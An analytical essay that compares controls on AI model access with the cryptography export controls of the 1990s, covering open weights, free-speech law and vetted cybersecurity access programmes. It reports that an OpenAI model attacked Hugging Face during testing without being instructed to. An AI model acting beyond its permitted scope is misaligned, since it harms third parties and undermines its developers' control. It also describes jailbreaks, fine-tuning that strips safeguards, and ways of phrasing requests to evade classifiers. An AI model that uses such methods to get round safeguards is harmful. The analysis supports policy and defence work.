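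Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society were eligible for a copy. According to CyberScoop, Meta said it would approve them case by case. The company wanted outsiders to study the model and help correct its faults, which they could do much more thoroughly with the weights than through a chat window.

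The restriction lasted about a week. Someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the message board 4chan on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central copy to take down. Members of 4chan soon claimed to be running the model on their own computers.

Vice called this the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Vetting by affiliation could hardly have prevented it, because Meta gave every approved user a complete copy of the model, and a single careless or disloyal user could leak it.

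In June, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), two members of a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to ask Meta how it had assessed the risk, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it would change its policies now that anyone could get the model. Their letter showed that politicians were worried, but not that the leak had caused serious harm. Meta then moved towards more openness, publishing the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most people and companies to use them.

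### The dispute over open weights

In 2023, several researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their development. Howard, who had been undecided about GPT-2, opposed them. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will be used harmlessly, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insisted on safety would therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The few people inside the companies would still have the full model, which would make them very powerful if AI became very powerful.

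Howard expected others to respond by stealing the weights, or by spending the roughly $100 million he thought it would take to train a rival. He also expected ambitious people to seek jobs at the companies and in the agencies that licensed them, and thought a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI instead, to require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive equipment, and to secure that equipment. He granted that protecting every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but thought it would be a smaller one than policing every computer.

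There is some tension in Howard's argument, because if weights are as easy to steal as he says, a few companies cannot keep control of them for long. His answer is that the weights would go to groups with a lot of money or few scruples, and honest people without $100 million would be left out. This is a serious point about condition 6, though it applies more to a leaky restriction than to a tight one. Howard is less convincing when he says that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face while the company was only testing it. Howard could call a test a use, but then a rule limited to uses would have to cover testing inside the laboratory.

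Clark had come to share part of this worry by 2024. He opposed licences for developing AI and warned that governments never return the powers people give them. American export rules on encryption are a partial counterexample, since the government dropped most of them in 2000, though only after a long fight.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make the dispute easier to settle with evidence by focusing on marginal risk. This is the harm that an open model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines and hosted models. To assess it, an analyst describes a specific threat, establishes how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope, then gathers evidence of what the open model adds and how hard that would be to defend against. If a library book explains how to grow a pathogen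 as well as a model does, the model's explanation adds little. The researchers found that most existing studies had skipped some of these steps, and that the evidence was too thin to say how much risk open models added.

The test guards well against exaggeration, and it would have improved OpenAI's list of fears about GPT-2. But it can mislead if each new model is compared only with the one before. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 10% raise it by about 160% altogether, though each looks minor. This is another reason to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe did, what rule the whole field should follow.

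*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, but argued that some models likely to appear soon could be dangerous enough to reverse the balance. Since no one can undo a release, it recommended that developers first assess the risks and look for other ways of getting the benefits, such as giving outside researchers special access.

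Experiments that year supported their concern about safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor for less than $200. Afterwards it refused about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, also undid the safeguards of a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents. Because it hosted the model, OpenAI could still inspect the examples or close the service, while Meta could do nothing about copies of Llama 2.

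These results are consistent with the work on marginal risk. They show that safeguards on open weights will not stop a determined person, but the harm that person can then do depends on what information the model contains. The models of 2023 probably contained little information that would help a poisoner and was hard to find elsewhere.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department, which had licensed encryption exports in the late 1990s, for advice on models with widely available weights. The department gave the task to one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In July 2024 the NTIA recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It judged the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to collect more evidence, evaluate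 it regularly, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

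## How AI differs from cryptography as a thing to control

People were comparing AI with cryptography before GPT-2 appeared. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that both run on general-purpose hardware, are immaterial, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It suggested that governments might therefore control AI much as they had controlled ciphers, but it gave the export rules on ciphers as an example of poor regulation to avoid. The list was fair in 2018, but the strongest models now depend on specialised chips, and their makers mostly rent out access instead of handing over copies.

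| Property | Strong cryptography, late 1990s | Open-weight AI model | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider has to copy | A page of mathematics or a short program | A file of gigabytes to terabytes, free to download | The same kind of file, which the provider keeps to itself |
| Cost of making an equal from nothing | A programmer's time | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | The same, or less with distillation |
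| Need for scarce chips | None | For training; less for running | For training and for serving many users |
| Withdrawal after release | Impossible | Impossible | Possible within hours |
| Going out of date | Slow; DES lasted about twenty years | Loses its lead in months but keeps its abilities | The same |
| What others can see of its use | That a message is encrypted, but not its content | Nothing | The provider sees every request and answer |
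| Makers | Hundreds of companies, plus volunteers | A small number, many of them Chinese | A few companies at the front |

### Copying, making and switching off

AI model weights are much bulkier than cryptographic algorithms and software. RSA fits on a page, and a mathematician can memorize it and carry it across a border. MIT Press could print all of PGP as a book. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes a typical model as a list of billions of numbers that takes up several gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. Printed at four characters per parameter, 5,000 characters per page and 500 pages per volume, it would fill 1.6 million volumes.

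The file's size helps a company guard it, since two terabytes leaving the company's network are easier to notice than a page of text. Size helps much less after a leak. A home connection of 100 megabits a second could download the file in about 44 hours, and members of 4chan easily shared LLaMA.

Cost is a much greater obstacle to making a rival AI model than it was to making rival encryption software. Zimmermann wrote PGP as an individual programmer, and it ran on ordinary personal computers. Training a leading AI model is very expensive and takes large numbers of advanced chips, which the United States already keeps from China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights are more like encryption than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because anyone can copy them instantly, and that governments should therefore control the hardware instead. Encryption didn't depend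 on special hardware that governments could control. The Clipper chip was an attempt to create such hardware, and it failed partly because software could do the same job.

This barrier gets lower with time. By Clark's rough estimate, the cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell 200-fold in five years, and distillation lets a rival learn from a model that somebody else paid to train. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that experts can take their knowledge to whichever country offers the greatest rewards and the best computing, and it uses the crypto wars as an example. The example fits poorly because cryptographers spread their knowledge mostly by publishing it. Anyone with a personal computer could then use it, whereas an AI researcher who emigrates still needs the chips.

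High costs also keep the number of makers small. Officials trying to control cryptography in the 1990s faced hundreds of foreign companies, but a government today could easily contact every maker of a leading model. Makers in other countries may not comply, however. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot operate without comparable export restrictions. A single equally capable rival would break condition 3, that nobody else supplies the capability, so having few makers helps only if all of them answer to governments that agree on the restrictions.

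The provider of a hosted model can also withdraw it, which nobody could have done with PGP. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, the company withdrew two models from everyone within hours.

The provider also sees what users ask, though it may not know who they are or why they are asking. Just Security notes that users can falsify their location, hide their identity, or embed a forbidden question in an innocent-looking coding task or piece of fiction.

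AI models go out of date faster than ciphers, which makes them easier to control in one way. A stolen model soon loses most of its commercial value, so its owner may need to guard it for only a year or two. But the danger can last longer. A model that could coach someone through growing a pathogen could still do so after better models appeared, and only better defences would make it less dangerous. In computer security, the danger does decline as people repair the flaws that an old model can find.

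### What each technology does to other people

We learn little about whether a government should control a technology from how easily it can. A cipher mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals can use it too, but the harm to others is indirect, because investigators lose one source of evidence and have to look for another. An AI model can look for a target, find a flaw in the target's software, write a program to exploit the flaw and run it. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had not been instructed to. Condition 4, that the AI does what its users intend, has no real counterpart in cryptography, since even a faulty cipher cannot start an attack.

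EFF replies that AI is a protective tool too. In June 2026 it cited an open letter in which security experts and executives complained that the export order kept developers from using the best models to fix flaws before attackers with nearly equal AI could exploit them. The argument closely resembles the one against export-grade ciphers, which left ordinary people with weak security while determined opponents found better ciphers.

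This is in some tension with EFF's suggestion that the restricted models were at most a modest improvement on what others already offered. If that is right, the order achieved little, but defenders also lost little.

AI and encryption also differ in how their protection spreads. Encryption protects only the people who use it, so everyone without a strong cipher went unprotected. When one defender uses a restricted AI to find a flaw in widely used software, the maker can send a patch to every user. A hospital may therefore benefit from the AI without access to it. The comparison with weak ciphers fits best where an organisation runs unusual or home-made software that no trusted defender will ever examine. Under condition 6, the balance of harms, such organisations bear most of the harm from restriction.

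### RAND's four analogues

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asks whether each technology threatened security or safety, whether it was dual-use, whether newcomers faced high barriers, and whether it depended on physical assets that a government could control. He answers yes to all four questions for nuclear technology. Encryption was also risky and dual-use, but newcomers could enter easily, and it is the only one of the four technologies for which he finds no controllable physical asset.

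He sees two similarities between encryption and AI. Both depend on computers but produce something that is not physical, and both have civil and military uses that give the government legitimate security concerns. He also sees two differences. Encryption began inside government and found commercial uses later, while companies have led the development of AI. And the risks from spreading encryption were probably smaller than those people now discuss for AI. Larger risks give a government more reason to restrict AI, but it starts from a weaker position, because no agency has ever had nearly all the expertise in AI, as the NSA once did in cryptography.

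Vermeer calls the history of encryption "a cautionary tale" for two reasons. First, he thinks the early controls worked because the NSA had persuaded universities and companies that its worries were legitimate, and failed once businesses needed encryption and felt shut out of the decisions. Second, export rules could not stop algorithms and software from spreading, and free-speech law put the rules' legal basis in doubt. He advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, or that sets national security against economic strength.

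His first reason probably overstates the role of persuasion. Inman, who ran the NSA when it sought that agreement, recalled that for years few people outside governments wanted encryption, which would have made limits on it easy to accept. If demand broke the agreement, AI is harder to control, because companies were already selling it widely before governments tried to restrict it.

The nuclear case supports his second reason. The American monopoly lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949. Vermeer notes that leaks of nuclear secrets could not be undone and that other countries could make the same discoveries themselves. Governments therefore focused on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which they could monitor. Dozens of countries have been able to build or acquire nuclear weapons, but only ten have done so.

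Vermeer thinks the right analogue depends on how dangerous AI proves to be and how expensive it is to develop. If dangerous AI remains expensive and depends on hardware that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear system could work, perhaps including an international agency. If AI turns out to pose little risk, he would leave most decisions to private bodies, as with the Internet. For AI that is both dangerous and cheap to develop, he warns against copying the encryption controls and prefers the example of genetic engineering. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments until a conference at Asilomar, California, had produced safety rules.

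He admits that voluntary restraint has limits. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite the rules, and AI developers, including many signatories, promptly ignored a 2023 call for a pause. The same model can also move from his expensive category to his cheap one as training costs fall, so controls on chips might hold back its first rivals but be useless against people who rebuild it ten years later.

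### Knowledge, copies and services

People who say that the crypto wars are back may be thinking of control over knowledge, over copies or over a service.

Control over knowledge means keeping others from learning how to make a technology. The history of cryptography is strong evidence that this is hard to maintain, since the NSA, the Patent Office and GCHQ all tried and the methods still became public within a few years. AI researchers published their methods freely for years, so it is far too late for a government to suppress the basic knowledge of how to train a language model. It might still keep a new, unpublished technique secret for a time.

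To control copies, a government has to stop a finished program or file from spreading. With cryptography, the record is mixed. Anyone could get PGP, but most people kept using the weak ciphers in their browsers until the rules changed. The lesson applies fairly directly to open weights, and to a hosted model's weights if somebody steals them.

The history of cryptography offers very little evidence about controlling access to a service. Hardly anyone in the 1990s paid a company to encrypt their messages, because the company could read them first, which defeats much of the purpose. People ran encryption software on their own machines, where nobody could switch it off. The nearest modern case is Apple's withdrawal of optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud from British customers, who could still encrypt their files with another program. By contrast, someone who loses access to the best hosted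 AI model may have no equally good substitute.

The three overlap. Distillation turns a service into something close to a copy, and a model's answers can contain knowledge that the law already restricts. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about military equipment, without jailbreaks. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably count as restricted technical data under the arms-export rules. Nobody built the equipment to check the answers, so the tests show that the problem exists but not how serious it is.

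American export law also has trouble with services. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. A person who types a question into a hosted model sees the answer but never the weights. The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay counters with the rule for object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

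Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover foreign remote access to controlled technology, because export controls had not traditionally covered software used over a network. He still finds the Commerce Department's authority plausible. He thinks the case is clearest for weights, and that some answers may themselves count as controlled technology. But a rule on weights would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, because they never receive the weights.

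### Whether free-speech law protects weights

In the 1990s, American programmers argued that requiring a licence to publish source code amounted to licensing speech, and the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech. The same argument could limit how the government regulates AI. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, told the NTIA that the First Amendment might require the government to tailor its rules on open models.

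Rozenshtein thinks the old rulings on source code do not apply to model weights. Courts protected source code as speech because people read it and use it to explain ideas to one another. Even a skilled engineer cannot tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, and people distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein borrows an objection from the legal scholar Orin Kerr that if a thing were speech because it teaches people about itself, handing someone a padlock would be speech about padlocks, and robbing a bank would be speech about bank robbery.

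Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He argues that a language model's weights are not instructions but data that encode a collection of speech people chose and arranged. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC, so the choice of transcripts expresses a point of view. He also rejects the objection that nobody can read weights, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and music needs no literal meaning to qualify for protection.

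Paradis's comparison of a language model to a compact disc is weaker than it looks, because a disc plays back a particular work that somebody made, while a model can produce countless answers that nobody wrote or chose. He concedes that a model abstracts its data much further than a recording does, but says there is no reason under current law why this should matter.

Much depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, which Paradis favours, the government has to show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Under the looser test for partly expressive conduct, the law has to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict expression no more than necessary. A court can therefore accept that a program is speech and still uphold a restriction on it, as a federal appeals court did in 2001 when it upheld an order against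 distributing a program for unlocking DVDs.

The most recent appeals decision concerns a 2018 New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give files for 3D-printing firearms to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence. The exception for licence holders is a form of vetted access. In *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit accepted that the First Amendment covers some code, but excluded "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The publisher lost because its complaint did not explain what its files expressed, and it had declined a chance to add the details. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, claiming that the appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech.

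That test seems to favour Rozenshtein's view of weights, but a researcher who publishes them so that others can study how a model works might still meet it. The Third Circuit asked how people use code or intend it to be used, and AI researchers examine weights for scientific reasons. A well-prepared case about weights might therefore get further than the one about gun files did.

EFF argues that restricting access to models raises the same concerns about speech as restricting encryption did. The rulings on source code give this argument little direct support when a model is hosted, because the provider publishes no code. But the users may have a claim of their own. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on distributing weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because a machine reads its code. In 2024 he could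 answer that most people used models over the internet and did not need the weights, but that answer no longer works if a government shuts down the hosted service.

Legal writers also disagree about whether a model's answers are speech. Salib argues that they are not best understood as anyone's protected speech, which would leave lawmakers considerable room to write safety rules. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that they are protected speech and that states can regulate them only within narrow limits. No ruling from the crypto wars settles this, because an encryption program does not write anything. The old cases may be more useful on procedure. The panel in Bernstein's case objected to officials having almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and a court that considered a model's answers speech could raise the same objection to an unexplained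 order against a model.

All of this applies only in the United States, and a ruling there in favour of open weights would not stop another government from banning them.

### Four predictions

If AI follows the course of cryptography, foreign suppliers will quickly offer what the government restricts, determined users will evade the controls, the controls will harm people at home, and the government will eventually relax them. Any of these predictions could be wrong, and the differences between the two technologies affect each one differently.

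The high cost of AI weakens the prediction of rapid foreign supply more than it weakens the other predictions drawn from cryptography. Vermeer finds some evidence that American software companies lost market share to foreign firms that faced no such restrictions. But a German company could enter internet banking with better encryption because good encryption cost so little to build, whereas a foreign AI company needs money and chips as well as customers. The prediction is right if models outside the controls catch up with the restricted ones within months, even if only one or two companies manage it, and wrong if they fall steadily further behind.

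People needed no special skill to evade the controls on encryption in the 1990s. Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users got it anyway, and they may have been the people the agencies worried about most. A hosted AI model is harder for outsiders to access, because they have to find a jailbreak, use a false identity or steal the weights, and the provider can close a gap once it learns of it. These obstacles are still a weak barrier if skilled people can always find another gap. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' safeguards more than 70% of the time. To judge a vetted-access programme, we would need to know how often such people succeed against its strongest model and how long each method keeps working.

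Restricting cryptography harmed domestic users in two ways, through lost business and weaker security. The weak options that programmers added for export were still causing security problems in 2015, and Vermeer reports that researchers linked the same practice to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard that public safety organisations use around the world. Withdrawing an AI model leaves no such weakness in other people's software, so the harm should mostly stop when access returns, apart from break-ins that the model would have prevented in the meantime. This harm is also harder to measure, because nobody can identify the flaws that defenders would have found with the model.

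The government relaxed its encryption rules in stages, beginning with exceptions for trusted customers such as banks. It began to loosen the AI order much sooner. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use one of the two models again two weeks after issuing the order. This looks like the first stage of the same process, but a restriction can also stay in place permanently with exceptions for selected partners. Old models will probably become available whatever the government does, because they get cheap to reproduce. A stricter test of the prediction is therefore whether the public gets the newest models while they are still the best.

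## Vetted access programmes, 2025 and 2026

Shevlane pointed out in 2022 that the provider of a hosted model can give different users different versions of it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to do this on a large scale for computer security. Their standard models refuse most work on breaking into computers, but customers who pass a check get models that refuse less of it.

### Favouring defenders

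In June 2025, researchers set out a strategy called differential access, which aims to give defenders better AI than their attackers have. A company that considers only misuse will withhold any ability that looks dangerous, whereas one following this strategy also considers which defenders could use it safely.

The developer first grades the model's abilities by risk. It offers the least risky to everyone, perhaps even as open weights, riskier ones to vetted users, and the most dangerous to only a few. It then grades defenders by how securely they could handle the tool and how many people depend on them. A big software maker usually scores high on both, but a rural water company may have thousands of people depending on it and no staff who could run the model or protect it from theft.

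The water company may be better off with a service than with direct access to the model. With the company's permission, whoever controls the model uses it to carry out a simulated attack on the company's systems, then gives the company a list of weaknesses.

Supporters of differential access expect condition 3, that nobody else supplies the capability, to fail eventually. Attackers can use slightly weaker open models, steal the strong ones or, if they work for a large state, train their own. Supporters see this as a reason to hurry and want defenders to use the lead time, because attackers will gain an advantage if they get such tools before defenders do.

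### Matching users to risky subjects

Someone still has to decide which requests to answer, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* uses an example about viruses to show why this is difficult. A provider will refuse to explain how to modify a virus to evade the immune system, but an attacker can split that request into smaller questions, such as which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask the same question. The only information the model has about the user is what the user types, and anyone can claim to work on vaccines.

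The remedy is to get information about the user from outside the conversation. Most subjects would need no check. For advanced biological engineering, chemical synthesis and advanced computer security, the user would need an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. If the classifier was confident that an answer belonged to one of these subjects, the system would refuse an unverified user and explain which credential was missing. In borderline cases it would answer and record the answer for later review.

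Classifiers have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they check. A clever user can phrase a request so that the classifier misses it but the model can still answer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* suggests building the check into the model. During training, only examples from a risky subject would adjust a small added module, and a gate would learn to switch the module on whenever a response required that knowledge. If the gate switched it on for a user without the right credential, the system would stop the answer. The training method, gradient routing, has shown promise in small models but still needs testing in large ones.

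An affiliation check keeps out people who pretend to be scientists, but not real scientists with bad intentions, such as Aum Shinrikyo's head of biology.

Both designs leave the decisions mostly to the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes giving these decisions to regulators or national AI safety institutes, with tiers ranging from anonymous use of weak models to fully recorded use of the strongest. So far the companies run their own programmes, although the United States government takes part in some of the reviews.

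### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's guide for applicants, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, describes how one of these programmes works in practice.

1. Anthropic checks who is applying. An individual shows an original passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.
2. Applicants describe their security work. Those who want to carry out test attacks also need evidence that Anthropic can check for itself. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.
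3. Anthropic assigns a tier, which determines what the applicant may do and how many people may do it.
4. It loosens its computer-security classifiers to match the tier. The classifiers for biology and other subjects stay as they were, and every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities.
5. It keeps records of requests and answers so that software can flag suspicious use and staff can review the flags. The default period for its strongest models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers are exempt.
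6. If it sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing programs that exploit flaws | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
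| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

This check is more careful than the American export rules of the late 1990s, which favoured whole industries such as banking. It verifies applicants' identities and, in the Red Team tier, their record of similar work, but it can't verify their intentions. Condition 1, telling good users from bad, therefore holds only to the extent that a person's past predicts what they will do. Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest that they have the required security measures, including background checks on Red Team users.

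Even a good check would make errors. Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 people apply, 20 of them hostile, and that the check refuses 95% of the hostile applicants and 5% of the honest ones. It would stop 19 hostile applicants and admit 1, but it would also refuse 499 of the 9,980 honest ones, so about 96% of the people refused would be honest.

Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If they all reapplied and the check had the same error rates the second time, it would admit another 474 honest people and about one more hostile one. A hostile applicant who learned from the first refusal would probably have a better chance of getting in than this calculation assumes.

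Whether one hostile user in 10,000 applicants is tolerable depends on what the model can do. In computer security, the provider may notice the misuse and cut the person off, and defenders can often repair the damage. If the model could coach someone through making a pathogen, a single vetting error might cause a catastrophe.

### The classifier's safety margin

Because a classifier can't identify exactly where dangerous work begins, providers set it to block a safety margin of work that resembles dangerous work but is probably harmless.

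Suppose a classifier rates requests from 0 to 100, and only requests rated above 80 would really help an attacker. A provider that blocks everything above 80 has no room for error. If it blocks everything above 60 instead, then even when an attacker tricks the classifier into rating a request 15 points too low, the provider still blocks any request that should be rated above 75. But the lower threshold also blocks legitimate work rated between 60 and 80.

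Anthropic used similar reasoning about a jailbreak of its public model Fable 5. The jailbroken model found flaws in software and wrote a demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls this a borderline case for the safeguards. Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This is a reasonable way to judge a jailbreak, since it measures the help an attacker could not have got elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

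Fable 5's filters passed requests about computer security, biology, chemistry and distillation to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes customers who never ask about these subjects, so the share was probably higher for people who work in security. Early tests by security researchers also suggested that the filters might be broader than Anthropic's description implied.

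Vetted access lets the provider keep a wide margin for the public and remove some or all of it for people it has checked. Anthropic tested this on its Opus 5.5 model with ten challenges, each of which required planning and carrying out a multi-stage computer operation and could be attempted five times. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

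The last result, a 68% success rate, is about the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards. On this test, the classifiers did nothing to limit Red Team users. They still block some activities in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise Anthropic is relying on its vetting, its records and its ability to withdraw access. A hostile user who reached the Red Team tier would have nearly all of the model's capabilities until somebody noticed.

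The test also doesn't measure how often the Defense tier blocks work it is meant to allow. Anthropic warns approved users that this still happens.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It later became the access system for Daybreak, a larger security project that also includes an AI tool for checking code and a scheme for repairing free software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

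In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and offers the company's general models with looser filters, for work such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work, including test attacks.

OpenAI measured what share of a set of sensitive security requests each model would complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the special model for Red users, completed 95%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. TechRadar could not verify these figures.

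The small difference between ordinary and Blue users suggests that the filters were not the main obstacle to these requests. The general model was also trained to refuse them, and it still does after OpenAI loosens the filters. The requests involved advanced attack techniques, so the 2% may not reflect how well Blue works for routine defence.

On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, again giving Red users access first. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds and confirms exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". The company had reason to stress this after its models broke into Hugging Face that summer. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, the training included a simulation of that incident. OpenAI also tightened its identity checks and had the model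 check in with the company more often during high-risk work. Identity checks could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because no hostile user was involved.

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began with a much smaller group of about 50 partners. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most capable model, before any public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, describes the aim as strengthening defences against computer attack.

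On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water, health and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Anthropic wanted to release models this strong to everyone eventually, but it admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

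About a week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and said that its safeguards were now good enough. The company may have been close to finishing them on 2 June, but outsiders still had very little time to check a judgement that had changed within days.

Anthropic continued to sell each new Mythos model to vetted users and a filtered Fable model to the public. The newest pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Someone who got past all of Fable 5.2's safeguards would therefore have Mythos 5.2's abilities, so condition 2, keeping everyone else out, depends on the filters as well as the vetting. OpenAI's separate security models avoid part of this problem. The company claims GPT-6 Cyber is better than its public flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. A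 jailbreak of Astra would thus give an attacker a somewhat weaker tool than GPT-6 Cyber.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme that had given vetted security teams looser filters on its ordinary models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up the three tiers and gave all of them access to both kinds of model. By then the old division made little sense. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, but without them it completed 67.6% of the multistage operations in the company's tests, against 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. The company therefore needed to control who could switch off the safeguards on both kinds of model.

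### Biology

Researchers can also apply to use the advanced biological abilities of Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work, such as testing a bank's computers by attacking them, does not loosen the biology filters.

The filters may make little difference to ordinary scientists. On a general test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. But most science is unrelated to dangerous biology, so the loss could be much larger than this average gap for a virologist whose questions resemble an attacker's.

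Vetting is harder in biology than in computer security. A biologist's discovery usually takes much longer to protect people than a software fix does, so there is less reason to give many people access. A hostile biologist who needed only a few answers from the AI could also do the rest of the work in a laboratory, where the provider could not monitor it or stop it by withdrawing access.

### What defenders found

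The programmes have uncovered many flaws, although the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic claimed in June that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By October it was reporting that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds with Mythos models between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more. People had rated over 33,000 of these, about a quarter, as high or critical.

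Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times larger, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. ETV Bharat adds that there were only 33 reports and that organisations had classified their findings in different ways. Scaling up from such a survey is risky, since the partners who found the most may also have been the most eager to report.

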